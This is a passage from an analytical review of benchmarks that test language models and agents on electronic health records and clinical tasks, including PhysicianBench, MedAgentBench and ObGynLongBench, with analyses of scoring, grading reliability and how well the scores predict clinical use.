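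*s* = (*A* − 1/*n*) / (1 − 1/*n*)

| Options | Mean accuracy | Corrected | GPT-5.2 | Corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 62.3% | 49.7% | 75.4% | 67.2% |
| 5 | 56.7% | 45.9% | 70.5% | 63.2% |
| 6 | 52.0% | 42.4% | 66.8% | 60.2% |

The corrected figure falls by about seven points from 49.7%, but it would have stayed the same if models either knew the answer or guessed blindly. Unreadable answers can't be the main reason for the fall, because GPT-5.2 had none and its corrected score falls by the same amount.

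A more likely reason is partial knowledge. A model may rule out two options but be unable to choose reliably among the rest, so each added option is another chance to go wrong. The opposite extreme from blind guessing would be for every wrong option to have the same independent chance of causing an error. A score of 62.3% with three wrong options would then drop to 53% with four and 45% with five. The real scores lie between the two extremes, which suggests that models answer some questions reliably and are easily misled on others.

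The sets of questions also differ slightly because some relations, including about a quarter of those in the prognosis task, have too few usable wrong answers for a six-option version.

Adding answer options lowers the scores but hardly changes the ranking. The same eight models lead with four, five and six options. The patient and the medical decision are the same in each version, so adding options makes the quiz harder without making the case harder.

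### The same decision with more of the record

ObGynLongBench shows more directly how much accuracy models lose when they have to find the facts themselves. Xiang and colleagues wrote 1,500 questions based on the records of 976 pregnant patients at one Chinese hospital. Each question is about a decision at a particular point in a pregnancy, and they removed everything recorded after that point. On average, the remaining record contains 479 laboratory tests, 82 vital signs, 25 notes, six ultrasound reports and three drug entries, about 31,000 tokens in total. Because the notes are included, the benchmark isn't purely a test of structured data.

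The reference answers come from textbooks and guidelines. GPT-5.3-Codex turned their advice into rules, and a program searched the records for patients a rule might apply to. Language models then checked the matches and wrote questions with four options.

One of the topics is group B streptococcus, a bacterium that can infect a baby during birth. Doctors usually test for it at 36 or 37 weeks. But if it has already shown up in the patient's urine during the pregnancy, that is reason enough to give antibiotics during labour. Suppose a patient had such a urine result at 12 weeks, and the decision comes at 36 weeks. The model would answer the same question in three settings:

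- **Evidence only.** The prompt contains the urine result and any other facts needed for the decision.
- **One visit.** The prompt contains everything recorded on the day of the decision, so the urine result is missing.
- **Whole history.** The prompt contains everything recorded up to the decision, with the urine result among hundreds of other entries.

Xiang and colleagues tested 17 models. The table shows accuracy for seven of them and the average for all 17.

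| Model | Evidence only | One visit | Whole history | Lost from evidence to history |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79.1% | 67.1% | 68.7% | 10.4 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 78.8% | 61.2% | 64.4% | 14.4 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 77.4% | 62.3% | 64.9% | 12.5 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 75.5% | 58.5% | 59.8% | 15.7 |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 75.4% | 52.7% | 59.4% | 16.0 |
| Hulu-Med-30A3 (medical) | 74.9% | 55.8% | 53.9% | 21.0 |
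| MedGemma-1.5-4B (medical) | 64.0% | 48.1% | 41.3% | 22.7 |
| Mean of all 17 | 73.0% | 56.4% | 58.5% | 14.5 |

Replacing the selected facts with one day's records lowers scores by 16.6 points on average. Adding the rest of the history raises them by 2.1 points, even though it makes the prompt much longer. A longer record isn't always harder, because it may contain a fact the model needs to do more than guess.

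Every model scores clearly lower with the whole history than with the selected facts, since each score has a margin of error under three points. After correction for guessing, the average falls from 64% with the selected facts to 45% with the whole history, so the models lose about 30% of the answers they seemed to know. They also miss 27% of the questions even when they have all the necessary facts. For most models, therefore, gaps in medical knowledge and reasoning cause more errors than searching the record does.

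Only three models, all of them medical, did worse with the whole history than with one visit. Xiang and colleagues attribute this to input limits below 256,000 tokens. But Gemma-4-E4B and Phi-4-mini also have such limits and did better with the whole history, and the average record would fit within any of these models' limits. The three medical models' extra training may have made them worse at using long texts.

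With the whole history, accuracy also fell as the records grew longer. This comparison is weaker because longer records tend to come from later in pregnancy, when the decisions are different. The comparison between the three settings avoids this problem because the decision is the same in each.

ObGynLongBench also has a second grade, which Claude Opus 4.6 assigned to each rule:

| Level | Evidence needed | Mean accuracy with the whole history |
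|---|---|---|
| L1 | One clearly visible fact | 61.0% |
| L2 | Several facts from the same visit or nearby records | 58.9% |
| L3 | Facts from different times | 54.2% |

Only nine of the 17 models scored progressively lower from L1 to L3, although Xiang and colleagues describe the decline as consistent. The two best models, Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5.4 mini, scored five to six points higher on L2 than on L1. All 17 scored lower on L3 than on L1, some by less than a point. Each level has its own questions, so some of the differences in scores may come from the questions' medical content rather than from how hard the evidence is to find.

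The loss also depends on how the model reads the record. Three Qwen3.5 models averaged 75.1% with the selected facts and 59.6% when they read the whole history directly. Searching the history as agents raised their average to 64.2%, recovering about 30% of the loss. All 17 models tested are small or fast versions, and the open ones ran without extended reasoning, so the strongest current models might lose less.

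### Why is treatment both the easiest task and the hardest?

Treatment is the easiest of EHRBench's three tasks, with an average accuracy of 69%, compared with 55% for diagnosis and 47% for prognosis. In PhysicianBench, Liu and colleagues call treatment planning "consistently the hardest task type". The results don't conflict, because the benchmarks use the word for very different work:

| Benchmark | What the model has to do | Result |
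|---|---|---|
| EHRBench | Choose the treatment most likely to be prescribed from four to six options | 69% correct |
| EHRStruct (Synthea) | Decide whether penicillin is appropriate | AUROC of 51 to 53 where printed, close to guessing |
| PhysicianBench | Search the record, work out a plan, place orders and write the plan down | 16% of tasks completed, averaged over 12 agents |

An EHRBench-style question about patient 1042 might be which of four drugs, including ceftriaxone and magnesium sulfate, she probably got for pneumonia. Xie and colleagues point out that drug labels and guidelines explicitly link drugs to the conditions they treat, so a model can often recall the answer.

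A task in PhysicianBench's style might be to decide whether a patient should restart metformin after kidney failure. The agent would have to find her latest creatinine result, check her other drugs, choose a dose and order follow-up tests. It could fail the whole task by missing one item. PhysicianBench's treatment category also includes planning tests, which another benchmark might count as diagnosis.

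The word "consistently" is also too strong, because only eight of the 12 agents scored lowest on treatment planning. GPT-5.5 completed 40.7% of the 27 treatment planning tasks and 41.0% of the 26 prescribing tasks, a meaningless difference with so few tasks.

### Estimating difficulty from the answers

Examiners often measure difficulty from how people answer instead of deciding in advance which questions are hard. Item response theory is the standard method. In its two-parameter form, the probability that a test-taker answers a question correctly is:

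*P* = 1 / (1 + e^(−*a*(*θ* − *b*)))

Here *θ* is the test-taker's ability and *b* is the question's difficulty. When the two are equal, the probability is 50%. The discrimination *a* measures how sharply the question separates strong test-takers from weak ones. Software estimates all three from a table of who got which questions right. For example:

| Question | Weaker model (*θ* = −1) | Stronger model (*θ* = 1) |
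|---|---|---|
| Medium, separates well (*b* = 0, *a* = 2) | 12% | 88% |
| Medium, separates poorly (*b* = 0, *a* = 0.5) | 38% | 62% |
| Hard, separates well (*b* = 2, *a* = 2) | 0.2% | 12% |

In *Measuring Competency, Not Performance*, Luo, Wu and colleagues (2025) applied the method to 71 language models and 1,100 medical exam questions. They kept the 645 questions that seemed to measure the same ability as others on their topic. For new models, the fitted formula correctly predicted 83% of answers to questions that had not been used to estimate the models' ability. Its ranking of the models matched four of six outside tests slightly better than a ranking by accuracy did, and the other two equally well.

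The two-parameter formula isn't ideal for multiple-choice questions because it lets a weak model's chance of success fall to almost zero. A three-parameter version sets a minimum chance of success to account for guessing, such as 25% with four options, but it needs more data to estimate reliably.

No study appears to have applied item response theory to questions about structured health records. EHRBench would be a good place to start, since 31 models answered the same 81,000 questions. Researchers would need to use only one version of each question, because the method assumes that, among models of equal ability, the answer to one question doesn't help predict the answer to another.

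The method could also help find faulty reference answers. If strong models miss a question more often than weak ones do, the question has negative discrimination and someone should check its reference answer. This would be especially useful for health records, where many reference answers are unreliable.

### What would doctors score?

Difficulty grades estimated from models' answers show how hard the questions are for models, which may not match how hard they are for doctors. A program can easily count 25 rows, which a doctor would find tedious, but a doctor may quickly notice that a drug is wrong for a patient.

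Doctors' scores would help explain why a model did badly. For example, the models tested in EHRStruct scored little better than chance when judging whether a patient had a viral sore throat. If doctors did no better with the same table, the problem would probably be the table, but if they scored 95%, it would probably be the model. If doctors disagreed with each other, the question might not have a single right answer.

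A model's rating of a question's difficulty can't replace measuring it. *LLMs as Judges and Examinees for Medical Item Difficulty Prediction* (Xiong, Walker and Jiang, 2026) compared models' estimates with the results of real candidates in two American licensing exams, one for doctors and one for physician assistants. Claude Opus 5's ratings had rank correlations of 0.44 and 0.49 with the measured difficulty, where 1 would mean the same order and 0 no relation. A combination of open models did about as well. If difficulty follows a bell curve, ratings with a correlation of this size would put two random questions in the right order about two times in three, compared with one in two by chance.

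Clinicians who helped check the newer record benchmarks reviewed existing answers rather than working them out themselves. Three resident physicians reviewed 100 ObGynLongBench questions and, by majority vote, judged 96 reference answers correct, one incorrect and three uncertain. They could see the reference answers during the review, which may have made them more likely to agree. The 11 clinicians who reviewed PhysicianBench also checked existing tasks and solutions.

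Doctors could set a useful baseline by answering a sample of the questions. PhysicianBench's reviewers spent about 20 minutes on each task in a session. At that pace, one doctor could answer 100 questions in about 33 hours. A score of 90% would have a margin of error of about six points, small enough to distinguish it from the 79% that the best model in ObGynLongBench reached with the facts supplied. Several doctors should take the test, since one might be unusually good or bad, and they should have the same records and tools as the model.

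## What happens when models must carry out a clinician's task in a record system?

In a simulated record system, the best models complete over 90% of short tasks, such as checking a laboratory value and placing an order. On long tasks, which also require a medical judgement and a written plan, the best published score is 62%. In most of the failures that researchers have examined closely, the model reaches a sensible conclusion but leaves out a dose, a safety check or an order.

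### From message to order to note

PhysicianBench, which Liu and colleagues at Stanford published in May 2026, contains 100 tasks. One starts with a message from a 69-year-old woman who takes 15 mg of hydrocortisone a day because her body makes too little cortisol. She now reports fatigue, unstable blood pressure and a fast heartbeat. Acting as her hormone specialist, the agent must find the cause of the deficiency, decide whether the dose is high enough, arrange any referrals and save a written plan.

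For each task, the testing software starts a fresh FHIR server with the patient's record on it. The agent has 14 tools:

- **Nine search tools** read the record, for example its laboratory results or clinical notes, and leave it unchanged.
- **Four create tools** add an entry to it: a drug order, an order for a test or referral, an appointment or a message.
- **One file tool** saves the written plan.

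The agent has up to 100 turns to finish. Grading programs then check the orders on the server. They count only entries dated after the task began, so an old prescription can't be mistaken for a new one.

Claude Opus 4.6 made 44 calls on this task. The coded diagnosis was only "adrenal insufficiency, unspecified", but a note of a phone call gave the cause. The patient had secondary adrenal insufficiency, because years of steroid eye drops and opioids had suppressed the signal that tells the adrenal glands to make cortisol. The agent described the note as "very informative" but then diagnosed the primary form, Addison's disease, in which the glands themselves fail. Its main evidence was a high level of renin, a kidney enzyme, but the patient was taking valsartan, which raises renin. Addison's disease also usually lowers the hormone aldosterone, and hers was not low. The agent recommended fludrocortisone,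 a substitute for aldosterone that she didn't need and that can raise blood pressure.

Liu and colleagues divide the task into six checkpoints, of which the agent passed two. Their description of the failures implies these results:

| Checkpoint | Marked by | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Find the history, doses, test results and trends | Program and language model | Fail |
| Judge the current dose and the type of deficiency | Language model | Fail |
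| Propose a new dose | Language model | Pass |
| Order a referral to a heart specialist | Program | Fail |
| Say what to do if the symptoms continue | Language model | Pass |
| Write a complete and safe plan | Language model | Fail |

Liu and colleagues report that the agent named an urgent referral in its plan but never ordered it. However, the excerpt they print recommends a referral only if the patient's blood pressure is still poorly controlled after four to six weeks. The agent may therefore have chosen to wait, which the checkpoint counts as wrong, rather than forgotten to place the order.

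### MedAgentBench, the starting point

Most earlier tests of this kind used much shorter tasks. MedAgentBench, published in NEJM AI in 2025, has 300 tasks made from ten templates. Most take a single step, such as looking up one value or placing one order. In one of the harder templates, the agent checks a patient's latest potassium result. If it is below 3.5, the agent orders a new blood test for the next morning and 10 units of potassium for every 0.1 below that limit.

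The best of the first 12 models, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, completed 69.67% of the tasks. In *MedAgentBench v2*, Chen, Postelnik and colleagues raised the score to 91% with GPT-4.1, mainly by improving the tools and instructions. In the original test, agents had to write raw web requests, and a small formatting error could make a correct decision fail. The new version gave them ready-made search and order tools, a calculator and a tool for formatting the final answer.

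The researchers then let the agent store lessons from tasks it had failed, which raised the score to 98%. Some lessons filled gaps in the questions. In one template, the agent must order a new haemoglobin A1c test if the last is over a year old, but there is no instruction for patients who have never had one. The agent learned that ordering the test is marked correct in that case. Since all the tasks in a template share the same wording, the agent can learn from a few failures how to handle the rest. The 98% therefore partly measures how well it learned this test's conventions, although new hospital staff also have to learn such conventions.

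The latest published scores come from Chen, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Cura 1T*, a paper by the company Actava AI. Its medical model, Cura 1T, scored 94.0% and Claude Opus 4.8 scored 93.7%, a difference of one task in 300. Three of the other models in the paper also took PhysicianBench:

| Model | MedAgentBench | PhysicianBench |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 91.3% | 6.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 89.4% | 46.3% |
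| Kimi-K2.6 | 84.7% | 17.0% |

By a rough calculation, length alone could explain GPT-5.5's drop but not all of Gemini 3.1 Pro's. PhysicianBench tasks have an average of 6.7 checkpoints. If each task were equivalent to 6.7 short tasks in a row, GPT-5.5 would complete 0.894^6.7, or 47%, which is almost exactly its real score. Gemini 3.1 Pro would complete 54%, nine times its real score. Something else must have lowered Gemini's score, perhaps a poor fit with the simple testing program that Liu and colleagues used for every model.

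### AgentEHR: decisions without orders

*AgentEHR* (Liao, Xuan and colleagues, 2026) gives an agent a patient, a point in time and 19 tools for searching the raw MIMIC tables. The agent must then predict items in one of six categories: diagnoses, laboratory tests, microbiology tests, prescriptions, procedures or transfers between wards. This goes beyond searching a database, but the agent never places an order, so a bad prescription only lowers its score.

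The best setup, which used Grok 4.1 Fast, had an average F1 of 0.29, with scores ranging from 0.19 for prescriptions to 0.47 for diagnoses. As in the EHR-R1 study, scores are low partly because one hospital's habits are hard to guess.

The study is more informative about memory. Long searches fill the prompt with old results. Replacing these with a summary, a common remedy, lowered Grok's score from 0.250 to 0.224. Liao and colleagues argue that a summary may drop a result that seems irrelevant until a later one gives it meaning. When the agent wrote summaries but kept the full history, it scored 0.261. Adding lessons from solved cases raised the score further, to 0.288.

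### How PhysicianBench was built

PhysicianBench's tasks come from electronic consultations at Stanford, in which a family doctor sends a question to a specialist, who reads the record and writes back with advice. Liu and colleagues started with 185 cases and kept 100, covering 21 specialties. They based the reference solutions on the specialists' original advice, which is a better standard than a billing code or the drug the patient happened to get.

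The records come from Stanford's STARR database. To protect privacy, the researchers shifted dates and laboratory values, removed some diagnoses and drugs at random, added irrelevant ones and had a language model rewrite the notes. These changes could create contradictions, so reviewers compared the values in each solution with the altered record.

Eleven physicians reviewed the tasks by filling in a checklist. A language model edited each task in response, and the physicians accepted or rejected each edit. Tasks needed at least two rounds on average. Eight of the 11 physicians are general internists, and none specializes in endocrinology or hematology, the two largest specialties in the benchmark with ten tasks each. Liu and colleagues argue that a specialist had already answered each case, so the reviewers only had to check that the task reflected that answer. This is reasonable for the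 main recommendation but less convincing for the finer requirements in the checkpoints, which may go beyond what the specialist wrote.

### One success, or three in a row?

Liu and colleagues ran each agent three times on every task and report three measures:

- **Pass@1** is the average share of tasks completed in one run.
- **Pass@3** is the chance of at least one success in three runs.
- **Pass^3** is the chance of success in all three.

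GPT-5.5 scored 46.3% on pass@1, 57.4% on pass@3 and 28% on pass^3. The middle figure is odd. According to the paper, an agent with *c* successes in *n* runs of a task has

pass@*k* = 1 − C(*n* − *c*, *k*) / C(*n*, *k*)

where C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* runs from *n*. With three runs and *k* = 3, this equals 1 if any run succeeded and 0 if none did. Averaged over 100 tasks, the result has to be a whole percentage, which 57.4 is not.

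The published figure does fit a different formula, 1 − (1 − *c*/3)³, which treats the success rate in the three runs as the agent's true rate. Only one set of results for GPT-5.5 then matches all three published scores:

| Successful runs | Tasks |
|---|---|
| 3 | 28 |
| 2 | 21 |
| 1 | 13 |
| 0 | 38 |

The total is 3 × 28 + 2 × 21 + 13 = 139 successes in 300 runs, or 46.3%. The same calculation also reproduces the scores of Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7, so GPT-5.5 apparently completed 62 tasks (28 + 21 + 13) at least once, more than one would expect from the 57.4%.

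GPT-5.5 completed 28% of tasks three times in a row and 62% at least once. If every task were equally hard and each run had a 46.3% chance of success, those figures would be about 10% and 85%. The real figures are closer together because some tasks are reliably easy for it and others reliably too hard. But it also failed at least once on 34 of the 62 tasks it completed, so a hospital can't tell from one success whether the agent will complete the same task again.

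Pass@3 would matter in practice only if someone could pick out the successful run. A software developer can run tests and discard the programs that fail. A clinician would have to read three plans and work out which was right, and any orders placed in the failed runs would already be in the record.

### Scores since the spring

The best PhysicianBench score has since risen to 62%. *InclusionMed* (2026), a comparison of medical benchmarks from November, ran newer models with the benchmark's own agent software:

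| Model family | Liu and colleagues, May 2026 | InclusionMed, November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude | Opus 4.6: 32% | Fable 5.1: 62% |
| Gemini | 3.1 Pro: 6% | 4 Argon: 59% |
| DeepSeek | V4-Pro: 19% | V4.1 Flash: 55% |
| Qwen | 3.6-Plus: 14% | 3.8 Max: 53% |
| Grok | 4.20: 5% | 4.7: 47% |
| GPT | 5.5: 46% | 6 Astra: 46% |
| Kimi | K2.6: 17% | K3.1 Pro: 41% |

Claude Opus 5.5 scored 61%. The November scores come from a single run of 100 tasks, so each has a margin of error of about ten points and the order of the top few models could easily change. Nobody appears to have published repeated runs for these models, so it is unclear whether they have also become more consistent.

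OpenAI's models are the exception to the general rise. GPT-6 Astra had the highest average on InclusionMed's two tests of written medical reasoning, but it did no better than GPT-5.5 on PhysicianBench. It failed 20% of the checkpoints that required an action in the record, compared with 11% for Claude Fable 5.1. A model that gives good medical advice in conversation may still be worse at carrying out clinical tasks in a record system.

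There appear to be no scores for newer models on AgentEHR.

PhysicianBench gives the agent a full written instruction and nobody to answer its questions. *Are LLMs Ready to Assist Physicians?* (2026) describes a harder setting in which the doctor leaves out part of the request, a simulated patient gives ambiguous answers and the agent must also search a FHIR record. It concludes that even the strongest models tested are far from reliable as assistants.

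### Where do the agents fail?

Half of the failed checkpoints in the original test concerned clinical reasoning, which Liu and colleagues call the primary bottleneck. But reasoning also accounts for just over half of all checkpoints, according to the counts in *InclusionMed*:

| Type of checkpoint | Number | Share of all checkpoints | Share of failures, 12 older agents | Median failure rate, ten newer agents |
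|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finding data | 103 | 15% | 12% | 5% |
| Clinical reasoning | 356 | 53% | 50% | 13% |
| Placing orders and other actions | 112 | 17% | 19% | 17% |
| Written plan | 99 | 15% | 18% | 15% |

Reasoning accounts for about half of the agents' failures, but also for about half of the checkpoints, so the figures don't show that reasoning is unusually difficult for these models. The newer agents have their highest failure rate on checkpoints that require them to act. Better reasoning would still prevent the most failures because it has the most checkpoints.

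Liu and colleagues also looked at why GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6 failed. In reasoning, both usually reached the right general answer but left out a detail such as a dose, a monitoring plan or a warning. Outright wrong conclusions, like the diagnosis of Addison's disease, were rare. GPT-5.5 did better mainly because it covered more of the required items and copied facts from the record more faithfully. In one case, Opus 4.6 wrote that a patient took no proton pump inhibitor (a type of acid-reducing drug), although the record listed pantoprazole, which is one.

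The models' most common failure when taking action was to write the right step in the note without creating the order. This could be more dangerous than omitting the step from both, because a colleague who reads that the patient needs a scan may assume that somebody has booked it, whereas one who sees no mention of a scan might ask whether it is needed. But the mistake should be one of the easier ones to catch, since software could compare the plan with the new orders and list any that are missing.

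Errors in the written plan often came from earlier steps. In the hydrocortisone task, the wrong diagnosis also made the plan wrong, so a single mistake caused two failed checkpoints.

### Should one missed checkpoint fail the whole task?

In PhysicianBench, a task counts as complete only if the agent passes every checkpoint. The failure rates in *InclusionMed* imply that Claude Fable 5.1 passed 608 of the 670 checkpoints (91%) but completed only 62% of the tasks. Its 38 failed tasks contained 62 failed checkpoints, an average of 1.6 each, so it passed most of the checkpoints in most of the tasks it failed.

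The strict rule makes sense for an agent that works alone. A patient who needs a drug, a blood test to monitor it and a follow-up visit isn't safe with only two of the three. If a doctor reviews the work, the rule understates how useful the agent is, because adding one missing blood test takes far less time than writing the plan from scratch. But the doctor has to notice that the test is missing, which may be harder when the rest of the plan is thorough.

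Neither the strict score nor the share of checkpoints passed measures how much harm a mistake could do. For example, a plan fails the last checkpoint in the hydrocortisone task whether it leaves out the date of the next appointment or recommends an unsafe drug. A better report would count harmful actions separately from omissions, much as the EHRSQL competition penalised wrong answers but not refusals. Doctors would need to grade the severity of each mistake, but the best model failed 62 checkpoints, so this would take a few days at most.

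### Can a language model mark the work?

PhysicianBench has three kinds of grader, and only one works without a language model:

- **Code graders** search the server for the expected order and check details such as the drug, dose and frequency.
- **Hybrid graders** compare a value in the agent's note with one calculated from the record. For a CHA₂DS₂-VASc stroke-risk score, a program works out the right number from the codes, a language model finds the agent's number in the note, and the program compares them.
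- **Language-model graders** read the note and mark it as pass, partial or fail against a list of required points.

The code graders are the most reliable, but they can check too little. A grader that checks only whether the right order exists will miss a second order that the patient doesn't need.

Language models mark most of the clinically important judgements, including four of the six checkpoints in the hydrocortisone task. Physicians reviewed the marking criteria, but Liu and colleagues do not report how often the model's marks agree with a physician's. The 97% agreement in FHIR-AgentBench was mostly on short facts, and deciding whether a plan gives an adequate reason for a new dose is much harder.

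Even a small rate of grading errors has a large effect under all-or-nothing scoring. If graders wrongly failed 2% of correct checkpoints, an agent that did everything right would be credited with only 87% of tasks (0.98^6.7). Inconsistent marking would also make agents look less reliable than they are, because the same work could pass in one run and fail in the next. Lenient marking would make them look more reliable than they are. Without a comparison with physicians, nobody can say which error is more common.

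*Medmarks* (Warner, Grandhi and colleagues, 2026), a collection of 30 medical benchmarks, used two language models to mark most open-ended answers so that the result didn't depend on one model's bias. When people compared candidate markers, they clearly preferred GPT-5 nano, a very small model, for one set of diagnostic cases, so a stronger model isn't always a better marker. The researchers also noticed that some newer models have enough medical knowledge to overrule a poor reference answer. This can make a mark more accurate, but it partly replaces the published standard with the marker's own output.

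As a simple check, several physicians could mark a few hundred checkpoints without seeing the model's marks. The rate at which the physicians disagreed with each other would show how much agreement one could reasonably expect from a model.

### A hospital without real patients

*Synthetic Hospital*, published in September 2026, uses invented patients to avoid both privacy restrictions and incomplete reference answers. Its 1,268 patients and 5,602 hospital or clinic visits come from public exam questions for medical students. A language model extracts the diagnoses and findings from each question, and a program links them to standard codes. The program then combines questions into one patient if the age and sex are compatible and the cases share a diagnosis. For example, one 58-year-old man has a burst appendix, a diabetic crisis eight months later and respiratory failure eight months after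 that.

The program sets the main diagnoses before a language model writes the story that connects the visits, so an agent can't miss one because a hospital coder forgot to enter it. Anyone can also download the records, whereas access to MIMIC requires approval.

*Synthetic Hospital* tested the realism of its invented records by asking ten physicians to tell them apart from real ones. Each physician looked at five invented records and five real ones from MIMIC-IV. They were right 53% of the time, when guessing would give 50%. Before the test, the real records were converted to the format of the invented ones, and sections that only one kind contained were removed. Without this step the format would have given the answer away, but because of it the test shows little about how the records compare in their original form. Ten records are also too few to support the paper's claim that invented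 records are "indistinguishable from real".

The record system offers FHIR access and 13 tools, but the scored tasks require writing reports rather than placing orders. The table shows scores, on a scale of 0 to 1, for the best of ten models, including GPT-5.3 and Claude Opus 4.6, and the average for seven physicians who did the tasks for 13 of the patients.

| Task | Best model | Physicians |
|---|---|---|
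| List the patient's diagnoses | 0.73 | 0.66 |
| Summarise the record | 0.55 | 0.05 |
| Find the relevant sections | 0.83 | 0.89 |
| Work out the reason for a scan | 0.52 | 0.28 |

The physicians' score of 0.05 for summaries casts doubt on the measure. A summary scores well by mentioning a long list of findings, 20 in the case of the 58-year-old man, and the physicians probably wrote a few lines about what mattered most. A model that scored 0.55 listed more of the expected findings, but that doesn't make its summary 11 times as good. The diagnosis scores are more believable, and individual physicians scored from 0.21 to 0.89.

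*Synthetic Hospital* also tested whether models do better when they search the record themselves. GPT-5.3 scored 0.71 on diagnoses when it had the relevant parts of the record in its prompt and 0.84 when it searched as an agent. On summaries, searching lowered its score from 0.34 to 0.14. The gain on diagnoses may be partly an artefact, because Llama 4 Scout, one of the weakest models without tools, scored highest as an agent, with 0.89. Perhaps the record system contains a coded list of diagnoses that an agent can copy.

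*Synthetic Hospital* mainly lacks the disorder of a real record, as it doesn't deliberately simulate missing data, contradictions or documentation errors. In the hydrocortisone task, the diagnosis code was vague, the cause was in a phone note and a blood result was misleading. Exam writers tend to leave out such conflicts. The mix of diseases in *Synthetic Hospital* also reflects what examiners like to ask about rather than what patients usually have.

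A model may also have learned the benchmark's source material in training. The benchmark keeps the answers for 268 patients secret, but those patients are based on public exam questions.

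## What separates a benchmark score from safe clinical use?

Safe clinical use depends not only on accurate answers but also on how well a model works on a hospital's own records, how much harm its mistakes do and whether clinicians act on its advice. Assistants built into record systems saved staff time in one trial and reduced clinicians' errors in another study. But a randomised trial that followed patients for two weeks found no improvement in their health.

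### Can an exam score predict performance on real patients?

Construct validity is how well a test measures the ability it is said to measure. Alaa, Hartvigsen and colleagues (2025), in *Medical Large Language Model Benchmarks Should Prioritize Construct Validity*, borrow the idea from psychology, where researchers ask, for example, whether a depression questionnaire really measures depression. They argue that benchmark builders should state what a score is supposed to mean and check that claim against hospital records.

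They tried this with MedQA, a popular set of questions from American medical licensing exams. For each question, they found ten doctors' notes from a large academic hospital whose plan included the correct answer, which was a drug or a diagnosis. The models then had to make those decisions without a list of options. The table gives accuracy in percent. The last column is calculated from the others.

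| Model | MedQA | Real cases | Real cases, if right on the matching question | Real cases, if wrong on it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PMY MedLlama | 75 | 36 | 45 | 9 |
| GPT-4 | 71 | 28 | 29 | 26 |
| JSL MedLlama | 61 | 37 | 49 | 18 |
| Chimera Llama | 60 | 45 | 48 | 41 |
| Biomerge | 57 | 36 | 49 | 19 |
| Llama 3 | 54 | 48 | 56 | 39 |
| Orpomed | 49 | 24 | 38 | 11 |

Alaa and colleagues report that models were only slightly more accurate on real cases that matched MedQA questions they had answered correctly than on real cases overall. They conclude that a right answer on MedQA doesn't strongly predict a right decision in practice. But the overall figure includes the cases that match correct answers. If *m* is the accuracy on MedQA, *r* the accuracy on all real cases and *α* the accuracy on cases that match a correct answer, then the accuracy on the remaining cases is (*r* − *mα*) / (1 − *m*).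 For PMY MedLlama that is (0.36 − 0.75 × 0.45) / 0.25, or 9%, compared with 45% after a right answer. If all the figures cover the same cases, this model's exam answers do show which topics it knows.

MedQA scores are much less useful for choosing between models. PMY MedLlama came first on MedQA but tied for fourth on the real cases, while Llama 3 came sixth on MedQA but first on the real cases. The rank correlation between the two sets of scores is about zero. This is limited evidence because it comes from only seven old models. GPT-4 also often gave no answer on the real notes, but excluding it raises the correlation only to about 0.1.

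Alaa and colleagues want to keep benchmarks. Anyone can rerun a public test, but most researchers can't install every new model in a hospital. They suggest that hospitals use their own records to check how well public benchmark scores hold up, and publish the results without releasing patient data. Nobody appears to have done this for a benchmark of structured records.

An imperfect benchmark can still rank models usefully. EHRBench's ranking, for example, changed little when a different model wrote the questions. But a ranking may not carry over to another benchmark. Gemini 3.1 Pro slightly beat GPT-5.5 on MedAgentBench but fell far behind it on PhysicianBench. A benchmark is therefore safer for ruling out weak models than for choosing among the strongest.

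### Do the tests cover what hospital staff ask for?

MedHELM, a Stanford project published in *Nature Medicine* in 2026, is based on a list of medical tasks instead of an exam. *Adoption and Use of LLMs at an Academic Medical Center* (Shah, Ambers and colleagues, 2026) describes it as 121 clinician-checked tasks and 37 benchmarks. The tasks include supporting clinical decisions, writing notes, communicating with patients and handling administration. Most models did well at writing documents and messages but struggled with clinical decisions.

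Even this list left out many common requests. Shah and colleagues, who run ChatEHR, an assistant in Stanford's record system, automatically sorted its users' requests into 849 groups. Only ten of the 20 most common tasks matched one in MedHELM. Clinicians agreed with about 74% of the medical labels they checked, so the exact count is uncertain.

Benchmarks of structured records have a similar gap. Many of their questions ask for a value, a count or a sum. *Real-World Adoption, Use, and Governance of an LLM-Based Electronic Health Record Search* (Yeh, Gao and colleagues, 2026) analysed 80,465 requests to Scout, an assistant at Duke University's hospitals. About 40% were for a summary or synthesis and 16% were for retrieval. Of the 6,641 requests in an earlier pilot, only 207 focused on laboratory values or vital signs and 371 on drugs. A good summary still needs correct values from the tables,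 but the model must also select the ones that matter.

### BRIE, a test that can be renewed

*A Living Benchmark for Information Retrieval from Electronic Health Records* (Cahoon, Stanwyck and colleagues, 2026) introduces BRIE, which is closer to this work. BRIE tests whether a model can find what a doctor needs to know when admitting a patient. It uses only notes, so it doesn't test table reading, and Cahoon and colleagues say structured data could make it more realistic.

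Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote the questions from a patient's admission note and a list of facts from all the earlier notes. The admission note shows what mattered to the doctor that day, but every answer has to come from the earlier notes. This produced 675 questions about 68 Stanford patients. Two physicians reviewed each question. They judged 84% of the questions clinically relevant and 92% of the answers consistent with the record, but only 73% of the questions natural-sounding. Cahoon and colleagues kept 508 of the 675 questions.

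The main score, fact recall, is the share of the facts in the reference answer that the model mentions. The best of nine models, Claude Opus 4.7, reached 0.78. The models rarely invented facts, as the record supported 99.2% of those in a sample of replies. They mostly failed by leaving facts out. When asked about a patient's history of pancreatitis, Gemini 2.5 Pro listed attacks in 2020 and May 2022 but omitted two admissions later in 2022 at which the level of lipase, a pancreatic enzyme, was normal. A doctor could catch a wrong date by looking it up, but would have to reread the record to notice a missing admission.

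Some of the facts missing from the replies may not have mattered, because BRIE gives every fact equal weight. Four physicians also found that 87 of 100 questions could reasonably be read more narrowly, which would change the answer. Scoring each reply against the valid answer it matched best raised recall by 0.12. This gain is an upper limit, because taking the best of several scores always favours the model.

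Hospitals can update the test by rerunning the question generator on new patients. Cahoon and colleagues did this with admissions from 2026, two years after the last admissions in the original set, and no clinician edited the new questions. Qwen 3.5 27B scored 0.70 on the new set and 0.73 on the old one. A hospital could use fresh sets to check an assistant every few months.

### What changes when a model leaves the benchmark?

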